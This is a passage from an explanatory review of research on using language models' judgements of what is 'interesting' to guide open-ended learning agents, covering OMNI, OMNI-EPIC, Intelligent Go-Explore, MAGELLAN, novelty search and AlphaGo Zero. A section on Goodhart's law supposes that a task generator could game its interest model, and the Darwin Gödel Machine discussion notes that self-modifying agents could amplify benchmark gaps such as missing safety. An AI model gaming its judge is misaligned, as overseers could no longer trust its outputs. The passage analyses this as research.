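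OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks in Crafter, about 68 compared with 46 for learning progress alone, although it hardly practised them. This is probably because the game's tasks build on one another. An agent that practises making a pickaxe has to gather wood several times, so it gets good at collecting three or four pieces without having that as its goal. An agent guided only by learning progress spent much of its practice on such repeats, and mastered fewer of the harder skills that make further repeats possible. Neglecting the boring tasks therefore did OMNI no harm here, but it would if one of them taught something the interesting tasks do not.

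### A near-tie with the right answers

To test the model's judgment, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a hand-written "oracle" rule. In Crafter, the rule gave full weight to the 15 interesting tasks and 0.001 to all the others. In BabyAI, it gave full weight to tasks with a single instruction. OMNI did almost exactly as well as the oracle in both environments, and only one comparison showed a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model captures key aspects of what people typically find interesting.

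That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The oracle is the experimenters' own classification, made without input from a wider group of people (a later section covers studies that did ask people). The Crafter prompt had already illustrated this classification, so the near-tie mainly shows that GPT-3 could apply a rule about repeats nearly as reliably as a program that had the list.

Another control experiment supports this reading. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model of the kind ELLM uses and a program that clusters task descriptions with similar vectors. A task counted as boring if it fell into the same cluster as one already marked interesting. When numerical repeats were the only boring tasks, this method did as well as OMNI, so GPT-3 was not needed for a problem this easy.

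The similarity measure was no longer enough when Zhang and colleagues added compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". It overestimated how new these tasks were, because a long compound sentence is unlike either of its parts. GPT-3's judgements reflected the fact that an agent able to do both parts has little to gain from doing them together. In this version, which ran for 30 million steps instead of 100 million, OMNI learned 96 tasks, learning progress alone 67, and the oracle 101. The similarity measure did significantly worse than OMNI. This is better evidence for using the language model than the main experiment, because here a simple measure of difference could not replace the model's judgement.

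In a further version, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, so that "gather wood" appeared beside "collect wood". GPT-3 classed the synonyms as boring, as most people would. This was a mistake, because the agent knew no English. It received each task as a collection of words and had to learn from scratch what "gather" referred to. With OMNI, the agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, while with an oracle that counted the synonyms as interesting it learned 389. When the researchers added to the prompt that the agent did not understand language, OMNI's total rose to 393.

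The problem was easy to fix once someone had noticed it. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their judgments when given the agent's success rates, which differed between synonyms, so a model might sometimes detect the problem without human help. Zhang and colleagues present this only as a preliminary finding.

*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) accepts that OMNI works in practice, but makes the general objection that the tasks a person would learn from are not necessarily the ones an artificial learner would learn from. The synonyms are a small, clear example, because GPT-3 correctly predicted what would bore a person but misjudged what this agent needed.

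### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

In Crafter or a simulated kitchen, the agent can do only what the designers allowed for. Faldor and colleagues loosened this limit in OMNI-EPIC, where EPIC stands for "Environments Programmed in Code".

The system starts with an archive of three simple tasks, one of which is to cross a bridge with gaps. In each round, it picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones the agent failed to learn. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard. It then writes the task as a program for a physics simulator. If the program does not run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

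OMNI-EPIC then checks a second time whether the new task is interesting. The model that proposed it was given only a handful of earlier tasks, so it may have reinvented one stored elsewhere in the archive. The system therefore looks up the new task's nearest neighbours, the archived tasks whose descriptions and code have the most similar vectors. The language model compares the new task with these, and the system discards the task if the model judges it uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues liken this to research, where someone gets an idea from a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

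If the task passes, a simulated robot modelled on R2-D2 trains on it. The robot can drive forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. Training starts from the policy for the most similar task already solved. The language model also writes a short program that checks whether the robot has succeeded. After a failure, the model revises the task, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world. If repeated attempts fail, the task is archived as a failure, which helps the model avoid similar ones.

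Faldor and colleagues first ran the system for 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that every task was solvable. None of the three starting tasks had moving objects. Later tasks included shooting a ball at moving targets, crossing platforms that rise and fall, and fetching objects from several rooms.

They also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe most fully, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the model rejected one more as uninteresting. Learning some tasks helped with later ones. One robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps, and another learned to cross a bridge with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot that started from the policy for moving segments learned to cross it. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system left the pushing out of later platform tasks.

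However, the record of successes is not very reliable. When 50 people judged the robots' attempts, they agreed with the checking program 72.7% of the time. Since the system builds new tasks on old successes, a wrong verdict from the program can mislead it about what the robots are ready for.

To isolate the effect of asking for interesting tasks, Faldor and colleagues removed every such request from the prompts and dropped the second check. They also tested a version without an archive. To measure coverage, they turned each task's description and code into a vector, reduced the vectors to two dimensions, laid a grid over the result and counted the occupied squares. Over three runs of each version, the full system covered significantly more of the grid than either reduced version. This supports the claim that asking for interesting tasks leads to more varied ones, though the measure compares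 the tasks' descriptions and code, not the skills robots learned from them.

Their other measure counts the tasks of suitable difficulty that a robot eventually solved and that a language model rated as interesting compared with earlier ones. The full system again did best, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. This result is weaker evidence, because a language model's ratings of interest determine both which tasks the full system keeps and which tasks count. A system without that filter would be at a disadvantage even if people found its tasks just as interesting.

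Faldor and colleagues concede that some of the environments may resemble ones in the model's training data, although they found no copies online. Jakob Foerster of the University of Oxford argues in Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?* that such systems are not truly open-ended, because their language models learned from human data and no longer change. Julian Togelius of New York University calls language models "super normie", but suggests this may help by producing tasks that are new but not too strange to use.

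### Intelligent Go-Explore: choosing where to return

A sense of interest can also identify states worth returning to within a single task. Go-Explore, the method behind the record scores in Montezuma's Revenge, keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached. It returns to a promising one, tries random actions from there, and saves any new states it finds, so the agent does not lose track of a good starting point while exploring elsewhere. But people have to write the rules for what is promising and what is new. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a state counted as new if the agent had reached a new location or was carrying more keys.

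In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) used GPT-4 to make these decisions. The model picks which state to return to and which actions to try from there, and decides whether each new state is interesting enough to save. Lu and colleagues hope that it will also recognise valuable discoveries that no designer thought to write a rule for.

Intelligent Go-Explore was tested on puzzles and text games. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, as in (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The method solved all 100 problems within 150 operations and was on average 70.8% faster than an exhaustive search that follows one line at a time. Science News reports that it won 22 of 25 games in a maze where the player has to find a coin. None of the other methods won any, including language-model agents that reasoned before each move but had no archive.

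Lu and colleagues then took away GPT-4's decisions one at a time. The figures are success rates on the Game of 24, on a BabyAI task of putting one object next to another, and on a cooking game:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all the decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of state to return to | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive saves every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
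| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Go-Explore with hand-written rules | 38% | 4% | 0% |

GPT-4's judgments of what is interesting matter most for choosing states and filtering the archive. Removing them from either step lowered the success rate in all three games, by 4 to 36 percentage points. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because each version had only 25 attempts in BabyAI and the cooking game. Without the filter, the BabyAI archive also grew to about eight times the size.

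Random actions hurt performance far more, so much of the method's lead over the original Go-Explore probably comes from GPT-4 playing the games competently, and less from knowing which states are interesting. The comparison also puts the original at a disadvantage, since it normally takes millions or even billions of steps and had 250 in BabyAI. Every game had a set goal that GPT-4 knew, so "promising" could simply mean closer to winning. The experiments are good evidence that language models can guide exploration toward a known goal, but they provide little evidence about exploration without one or about unexpected discoveries.

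### When the model of interest becomes the target

OMNI replaces formulas for interest with a model's judgments, but a program can learn to exploit those too. Zhang and colleagues write that any model will reveal flaws once something optimises against it. If researchers trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting, the generator might eventually learn to produce tasks that are rated highly but are not interesting at all.

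The experiments put little pressure on the system to game the model's judgments. In Crafter, GPT-3 sorts a fixed list of tasks, and nothing in the system learns to influence its answers. OMNI-EPIC comes closer, because the model's approval decides which tasks survive, and the survivors shape later proposals. But OMNI-EPIC does not train the generator on those judgments, and its longest run produced only about 200 tasks. Gaming did not show up, as expected under these conditions, so the results offer little reassurance about a system that trains against its judge for a long time.

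Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. They take the idea from reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge examples of behaviour and a model learns to predict their judgements. That method can teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define, and they argue that the same is true of interest. People would review the model's assessments of tasks, and researchers would train it further on the corrections. This must be repeated as often as necessary, because a model that is corrected only once becomes a fixed target again. Zhang and colleagues add that such feedback could also suit the model to a particular field or steer it away from dangerous tasks.

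Nobody appears to have published a system in which people repeatedly correct a language model's judgments of what is interesting as the model chooses tasks for a learning agent, though several projects have built parts of one.

Three of OMNI's four authors worked on *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023). Quality-diversity methods search for many good solutions that differ from one another, and someone normally has to specify which differences count. The paper's system learns them from human judgements instead. In its image experiments, though, a model already trained on human judgements of similarity replaced people. That makes feedback easy to collect, but it brings back the fixed judge that the proposal was meant to avoid. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023), by a different group, took a similar approach and found that the resulting solutions were more varied by people's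 standards. Both systems learn what people see as different, which is only half of what Zhang and colleagues mean by interesting.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) is closer to learning what people value. It describes a model trained to predict which of two papers from the same field and year received more citations, and a second model trained to propose research ideas that the first rates highly. This is almost exactly the arrangement in the Goodhart warning, where a generator is trained to score well on a model of human interest. Citations reflect the judgement of a whole research community, but they record past interest, and no one reviews the new ideas during training.

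In *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance*, Morel et al. (2025) let a user guide the search and change its direction while it runs. They object that OMNI takes its idea of what is interesting from existing data, which makes it hard to adapt to a particular user. An earlier system, IMGEP-HOLMES, let users rate different kinds of outcome at intervals and steered the search accordingly. These projects have the live feedback that the others lack, but they do not use it to correct a language model's judgement.

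### What the same laboratory did next

Jeff Clune's group at the University of British Columbia, where OMNI began, still uses models' judgements of interest in some of its work. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model invent tests for another, or for itself. A filter like the one in OMNI-EPIC compared each new test with its nearest neighbours and kept 1,330 tests from 5,000 rounds. Human reviewers found 92.2% of the tests clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. The survey did not include a question about whether the tests were interesting, which would have checked the filter directly.

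The group's work on self-improving programs relies on measured performance instead. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The system stores each working version in an archive and picks one to modify next, favouring versions that score well on a coding benchmark and have few descendants. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of problems in a test of real software repairs, up from 20% at the start.

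No model of interest takes part in that choice, so the Goodhart problem applies to the benchmark instead. The researchers warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the fault could grow with each round of self-modification. They suggest letting the tasks change along with the agent, as in OMNI-EPIC, but leave this to future work. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematics, and lets the agent rewrite its own self-improvement procedure. Its main experiments still use fixed sets of tasks and choose versions by performance and number of descendants.

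This change of method doesn't count against OMNI, because coding has tests that a program can run, and a usable score reduces the need for an opinion about what is interesting. But the Darwin Gödel Machine also shows that a search can keep stepping stones without identifying them. The lineage of its best coding agent includes two versions that scored worse than their parents. The archive kept them because it keeps every version that can still edit code, and it gives each one some chance of being modified next.

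## The case for letting the learner's own experience decide

A model trained on human writing has a lot of information about what interests people but almost none about the particular program that is about to learn. Two separate arguments against human-interest priors start from this gap. One is that what is interesting depends on the learner, so the learner's own record is the best guide to it. The other is that human knowledge holds back a learner that could otherwise go beyond it.

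### Interest as the learner's own progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines interest entirely in terms of the learner. His ideal learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Each time it finds one, it rewards itself in proportion to the number of bits saved. Data are "beautiful" to an observer who can describe them briefly, and interesting for as long as the description is still getting shorter:

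$$I(D, O(t)) \sim \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}.$$

Here $D$ is the data, $O(t)$ is the observer's state at time $t$, and $B$ and $I$ are the beauty and interest of the data to that observer.

As an invented example, suppose a learner watches a lamp switch on and off in a regular pattern. Until the learner notices the pattern, it needs one bit for each of 1,000 observations. Afterwards, a rule of about 20 bits describes them all, so the learner earns a reward of about 980. A lamp that switches at random takes 1,000 bits however long the learner studies it, and a lamp that is always off takes only a few bits from the start. The learner has no bits to save in either case, so both lamps are boring. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for unusually large savings, such as those from Newton's law of gravity, a short rule that shortens the description of every falling apple.

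On this definition, whether something is interesting depends on the learner. The blinking lamp interests a beginner only until they have worked it out. Similarly, OMNI's agent could still learn from the synonyms that GPT-3 marked as boring.

Schmidhuber wants designers to build this curiosity in, because an agent that rarely earns an outside reward would take far too long to discover that curiosity is useful. He explicitly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

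Learning progress applies a similar idea to goals. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer of the French research institute Inria has spent two decades developing it, and he co-wrote *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025). *MAGELLAN* cites several experiments in which people who could choose freely among learning activities tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to do next. It also cites work in which physical robots learned to use tools in a few dozen hours by practising the goals on which they were improving fastest.

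If people choose what to learn by what helps them progress, human writing about what is worth learning is partly a record of what helped them, given their bodies and what they already knew. A human-interest prior gives an agent those choices. An agent with a different body and different knowledge might do better to copy the way people choose instead.

### Predicting progress over thousands of goals

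An agent has to measure its own progress in order to follow it, and this takes many episodes when the goals are sentences. OMNI regularly tests its agent on every task in the pool. With 25,000 goals, a single attempt at each would take 25,000 episodes, and the agent would have to repeat them regularly. Updating the record for a goal only when the agent practises it takes fewer episodes, but misses any improvement that carries over from other goals. Experts can sort the goals into groups and track each group, provided they know in advance which goals belong together.

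MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to predict how well the agent will do. The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters, which learns to act by reinforcement learning. A second copy of the model estimates the agent's chance of success at a goal $g$, written $C_\theta(g)$. Training adjusts the copy's trainable weights, $\theta$, to fit the successes and failures in the most recent episodes. Because similar goals have similar representations inside the model, a success at one raises the estimate for the others.

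The system also stores old versions of the weights. To find the learning progress on a goal, it compares the current estimate with the estimate from $N$ updates earlier:

$$\widehat{ALP}(g) = |C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)|.$$

If the estimate has risen from 35% to 60%, the progress is 0.25, and the agent practises that goal five times as often as one with progress of 0.05. It also picks some goals at random, and the share of random picks falls from all of them at the beginning to one in five.

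Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text world they built for the purpose. Each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a set of objects. Most combinations are impossible. Without water, for example, the agent cannot grow the plants that the rest of the food chain depends on. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% only involved picking something up, 3.2% involved growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores, and 0.1%, or about 25 goals, growing carnivores.

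In runs of 500,000 episodes with eight random seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Agents that updated a goal's record only when they practised it never mastered the carnivores. The agents with expert groupings learned faster than MAGELLAN, which Gaven and colleagues attribute to the random choices. An agent choosing at random gets a carnivore about once in a thousand tries if it picks among individual goals, but one time in five if it picks among five groups.

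MAGELLAN also made useful predictions about goals the agent had never practised. Its estimated success rates had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.09 for the expert groupings and 0.53 for the method that treated every goal separately. Its error was largest for carnivore goals, at 0.30. When the researchers replaced all the goals while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, and the agent continued learning almost without interruption.

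The learner-relative view can use a language model too. In MAGELLAN, knowledge from human text helps estimate which goals are similar for the agent, and the agent's own results determine which to practise. The human knowledge was not enough without further training of the language model, since the method did poorly when the researchers froze that model and trained only the small network on top of it. Gaven and colleagues warn against extending their results to real-world learning because the models were small and the environment was tightly controlled.

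### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, go further and drop progress as well. Their method, novelty search, is a form of artificial evolution. It breeds a population of small neural networks and lets those that behave most differently from their predecessors reproduce. The networks start simple and gradually gain connections. The novelty of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries:

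$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th most similar behaviour.

In the main experiment, each network steered a simulated robot through a maze, and the network's behaviour was the place where the robot ended up. Novelty was the average squared straight-line distance from that place to the nearest places where earlier robots had stopped. If a robot stops 1, 1 and 2 units from its three nearest predecessors, its novelty is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. A robot that finds a new corridor and stops 5, 6 and 7 units from its nearest predecessors scores about 37.

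The rival method rewarded robots for ending close to the exit. This could mislead the search, because some dead ends lay near the exit while the real route led away from it at first. Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which you can only escape by pushing your fingers further in. In the easier of two mazes, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the rival about 56,000. In the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for rewarding closeness to the exit and four for choosing the parents at random.

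Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is unlikely to wander forever, because many different networks produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to try than networks. The simple behaviours also run out first. A two-legged robot can fall over in a limited number of ways before it has to stay upright to do anything new. In a second experiment, with such a robot, novelty search produced walkers that got significantly further than those evolved for distance.

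People still had to decide what counted as different behaviour. When the researchers described each behaviour only by its distance from the exit, the search treated robots in opposite corners as alike if they were equally far away, and the success rate in the hard maze fell to 11 runs in 40. A very coarse map, which divided the maze into just 16 squares, did much less damage. The search took about three times as long but still usually reached the exit. The definition of difference is thus a weak human prior that affects which behaviours the search can distinguish but does not rank one place above another.

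### Why two critics of objectives helped to write OMNI

Stanley and Lehman turned this finding into a general argument about invention in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that the stepping stones to an ambitious result seldom resemble the result. *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* gives the example of someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago, who would hardly have begun with vacuum tubes, which the first computers needed.

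The idea came from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley built with his students. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), it showed users 15 similar images and produced a new set of variations on whichever one they clicked. In 2007 Stanley started from an alien face that another user had bred and ended up with an image of a racing car. He had only wanted more alien faces, according to the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2015), where he then taught. When researchers later gave the same algorithm finished Picbreeder images as targets, it failed to reproduce them.

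Lehman and Stanley's argument was against objectives, so it is consistent with their later work on OMNI, which relies on human interest throughout. Picbreeder's users typically clicked on whatever they found most interesting, so human interest determined every stepping stone on the way to the car. Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty as a stand-in for stepping stones that nobody can identify in advance. In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues count novelty search among the measures subject to Goodhart's law, and cite the 2015 book for the claim that people often sense what will be useful much later. On this account, a language model is a better stand-in for those stepping stones than a distance formula.

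The two positions are consistent, but Picbreeder supports OMNI less than it seems to. Its users reacted to images in front of them, including ones they could not have imagined beforehand. OMNI's language model mostly judges a short description of a task before the agent has learned to do it. Someone who finds a car interesting when it appears might not have approved of the alien as a step towards it.

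Stanley and Lehman now work together at Lila Sciences, a company that is trying to automate laboratory research. The company's *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes projects that combine language models with open-ended search, and plans for research on how to judge whether an idea is interesting. One team member designs software that can record the ideas a model has already suggested and prompt the model for different ones. Another, Thomas Sheppard, recalls working for a maker of synthetic diamonds, where he kept studying a batch that would have been thrown out under the company's quality rules. He thought the crystals looked odd, and they later proved to be just what the company needed. Here too, a person's interest saved something that failed to meet an objective, though only after the crystals existed.

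### AlphaGo Zero and the games it never saw

The case against human knowledge as such rests mainly on the board game Go, in which two players place stones to surround territory. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs learned to imitate expert moves, then improved by playing against themselves. In 2017 the company introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version that skipped the imitation, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues.

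AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which looks at a position and gives a probability $p$ for each possible move and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before every move, the program plays out 1,600 possible continuations, starting with the moves the network favours and shifting to those that turn out well. This search yields better move probabilities, $\pi$. When the game is over, training makes the network's output more like the results of the search and the outcome of the game by reducing

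$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. The improved network then guides the next round of games.

AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and after 36 hours had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but had started from human games. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11.

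The researchers also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human players. It played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. The network trained on human moves correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a collection of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days and 51.3% for the larger version after 40 days. Yet AlphaGo Zero was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

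AlphaGo Zero also learned things in an unusual order. It rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only much later in its training, although they are among the first things people learn about Go. A human-designed course would have taught ladders near the beginning, but the program surpassed all human players without such a course.

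It is less clear how much starting from human games weakened AlphaGo Master. Master had an Elo rating of 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. But Master also used hand-made features of the position and a different way of evaluating moves, so the human games may not explain the whole gap. Any limit they imposed was well above the level of the best human players, since Master had beaten top professionals 60 games to 0.

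### The proposal for an era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the lesson beyond games. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most of them, since new theorems and technologies are by definition absent from existing human data. They expect the most capable systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

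Silver and Sutton object mainly to what they call human prejudgement. In much current training, a person judges an answer or a plan before anyone has tried it, so the agent cannot learn a strategy that its judges undervalue. Silver and Sutton prefer grounded rewards, which come from consequences. For instance, a cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

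Silver and Sutton expect an agent that never tests what it has inherited to become an echo chamber of human knowledge. They support this with the history of physics. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People got past each stage by experimenting.

This essay discusses where the field should go and reports no new experiment. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more, so it is closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero. It shows how much a learner that starts from human knowledge can gain from experience.

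Silver and Sutton want people to choose agents' goals. In their sketch, a user gives a broad goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network turns it into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user reports dissatisfaction, the network changes the reward. They admit that people would have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents that move away from human ways of thinking could be harder to interpret.

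### Priors over goals and priors over means

A prior over goals favours aiming for some outcomes over others, while a prior over means favours some ways of reaching an outcome that is already fixed. The difference is unusually clear in Go, because human games enter the training formula in one place. To train the imitator, Silver and colleagues replaced $\pi$, the move probabilities found by search, with the human expert's move. The outcome $z$ still came from the rules of the game.

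Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance with no human input. The research paper, however, lists what people did supply: the rules, the scoring, the shape of the board and its symmetries. Because the rules and scoring define what counts as winning, AlphaGo Zero is evidence against a strong prior over how to reach a goal, but gives little evidence about whether people should choose the goals.

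ELLM and OMNI apply their priors to goals. A language model is used to pick out goals worth pursuing, such as chopping a tree, and the agent learns from its own experience how to move and act. Other designs use language models to restrict how the agent can pursue its goals. Qi and colleagues, for example, masked irrelevant actions, and the mask held their agent back when it stayed strict, much as the lesson from Go would suggest.

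When an agent explores without a task, almost none of its goals matter for their own sake. Chopping a tree is useful for the tools it leads to, and those are useful for something else. A prior over such goals is therefore a prior over means to ends that nobody has specified yet. Ladders, a capturing sequence in Go, are a fair comparison. A designer who rewarded Go skills in the order people learn them would have rewarded ladders early, yet AlphaGo Zero became very strong without such rewards. That result shows only that the human order is unnecessary in Go. To show that it does harm, someone would have to train a second program with rewards for ladders and see whether it ended up weaker.

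AlphaGo Zero also had two advantages that an agent without a task lacks. Its opponent was always about as good as itself, which kept the difficulty right, and every game ended with a clear result. Silver and Sutton suggest that pursuing a single grounded reward well enough in a complex world might require a wide range of skills. Nobody would then need to judge which skills are interesting, but relying on a single reward brings back the problem of rare rewards.

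The complaint about prejudgement applies more easily to goals. OMNI-EPIC discards a task that its language model rates as uninteresting before any robot has tried it, so it never tests that judgement. A grounded alternative would keep the task and measure whether it helped with later ones. This would take more practice and storage, and the benefit might appear only after many other tasks, but it could reveal mistakes that filtering in advance would hide.

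In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) describe an ordinary task in AI for science as a problem, a way of representing it, an objective, a set of tools and an evaluator, all usually supplied by people. A system can find surprising strategies within those limits, but its search cannot recover a property that the evaluator always ignores. They want systems that can also choose and revise the problem, starting by identifying "valuable unknowns". Identifying these requires some view of what is valuable, which experience alone does not obviously provide.

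### Learnable trivia

The main weakness of the learner-relative view is that an agent can keep making progress on things that do not matter. How serious this is depends on how the system measures progress. Schmidhuber's ideal learner would soon stop rearranging silverware, because once it had found a rule that covers all the arrangements, another one would yield almost no further progress. A system that keeps a separate record for each task could continue indefinitely, since every new arrangement starts out unlearned. MAGELLAN falls in between. If its language model represents the arrangements as similar, mastering a few lowers the progress it predicts for the rest.

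None of this helps when the trivia differ from one another. Every town's bus timetable has its own pattern, which a learner could work out and use to store the timetable in fewer bits. Each timetable is therefore interesting for a while under Schmidhuber's definition. He assumes that better explanations can only help, but that doesn't determine which ones to look for first. His learner also loses interest in a pattern if others are easier to find, so it could favour easy trivia over hard problems.

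The Little-Zoo experiments did not test this weakness. Their distractors were impossible goals, which an agent can learn to ignore using any measure of progress. Gaven and colleagues also did not compare MAGELLAN with a human-interest prior. Learning progress alone did worse than OMNI in Crafter, where some distractors were learnable, but progress was measured separately for each task, so the result may not hold for a measure that generalises between similar tasks.

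Novelty search has the same problem, and Lehman and Stanley measured it. They removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into the empty space around it. A robot could then count as novel by stopping at a slightly different spot in that space, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved the open one in only 5 of 100. The walls had been excluding trivial novelty, much as a human-interest prior is supposed to. Rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit did no better, solving the open maze in 2 of 100 runs.

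## Which goals these priors exclude, and whether published tests would show it

A human-interest prior that excludes trivial novelty, as the maze's outer walls did, may also exclude goals that are possible and useful. These goals are hard to count because there is no record of what an agent would have gained from a goal it never tried.

### Why a goal drops out

A goal can be excluded for at least five reasons. It is easier to find evidence that a prior excludes a goal than evidence that the exclusion leaves the agent worse off.

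| Reason | Example | Exclusion | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge to propose the goal | Making a wood pickaxe in Crafter | Documented | Inferred from the game's rules |
| Language cannot express it | Fine hand movements | Inferred | Inferred |
| It looks like a dull repeat | "Gather wood", for an agent that can "collect wood" | Documented | Documented |
| It has no human use | Standing at the edge of the map | Inferred | Unknown |
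| Its value shows only later | Placing several stones | Documented | Inferred |

Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe. Du and colleagues' prompt listed the verbs the agent could use, including "make", but not all the objects, so the model had to supply "wood pickaxe" from what it had learned about such games. It did suggest mining stone without a pickaxe, and even making a diamond.

Du and colleagues expect goals stated in words to help little with fine manipulation, but they did not test this. A simpler limit appears in their Crafter tests, where one of the seven later tasks was to plant two saplings in a row. The program that described the scene had no concept of a row, so the agent could not have learned this task beforehand. A programmer could add the word, but it is much harder to describe how tightly to grip a jar lid as it starts to slip.

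Some goals look like repeats to a person but not to the agent. The synonyms in OMNI are the clearest case, since the agent had to learn "gather" from scratch. Collecting more of the same item can also extend a skill, but OMNI's list of boring tasks includes collecting two to ten pieces of coal. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trained agents to reach any of 136 goals on command in Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter. After a billion steps, one of their agents could obtain one piece of coal in 98% of attempts, four in 76%, five in 41% and six in none. That game kept the hunger and monsters that OMNI's main experiment removed, so the figures don't carry over directly, but they show that a sixth piece of coal can be much harder to get than the first.

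ELLM discourages repetition by rewarding each goal only once per episode. Du and colleagues expected this to deter agents from regularly chopping four trees in a row, another of their later tasks. Yet Hafner notes that players must repeat several early tasks, such as gathering materials, to progress in the game.

Matthews and colleagues' 136 goals also include standing at the edge of the map, which the same agent managed in about 80% of attempts. A language model would be unlikely to suggest this, and the prior is meant to exclude such goals. They count as missed goals only if they turn out to be useful for something else, which can be hard to judge in advance. For example, lava occurs in the mountains along with the ores, so an agent that mines there has to know how to behave near it, even though standing next to lava sounds no more useful than standing at the edge of the map.

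The value of a stepping stone may become clear only once a later skill exists. The tasks OMNI labels boring include placing two, three, four or five stones. When Hafner trained an agent on Crafter's reward for 50 million steps, it learned to build bridges across lakes, block arrows with stones, and close cave entrances to keep out zombies. Someone who judges "place three stones" only by its description sees a repeat of "place stone" and misses its use in building a bridge. No experiment shows that OMNI's label kept an agent from building a bridge, and shelters would have had little use in OMNI's version of the game, which left out survival.

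### Hard and soft exclusion

ELLM completely excludes any goal that its language model never suggests, because that goal earns no reward however long training lasts. OMNI-EPIC does the same with any task that its model rejects, because no robot ever tries it.

Errors can reward an agent for goals that a hard exclusion would otherwise rule out. With Du and colleagues' learned captioner, achievements that shared words such as "wood" or "stone" often triggered one another's rewards. An agent might therefore earn a reward for making a pickaxe when the model had suggested something else made of wood. These errors are not a reliable way to reach excluded goals, because they also reward the wrong behaviour elsewhere.

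OMNI's exclusion is soft, because a boring task stays in the pool with its weight multiplied by 0.001. Suppose that the 15 interesting tasks and the 90 boring ones all show equal learning progress, and leave out the impossible tasks, which could only lower the shares. The total weight is

$$15 \times 1 + 90 \times 0.001 = 15.09,$$

so each boring task gets

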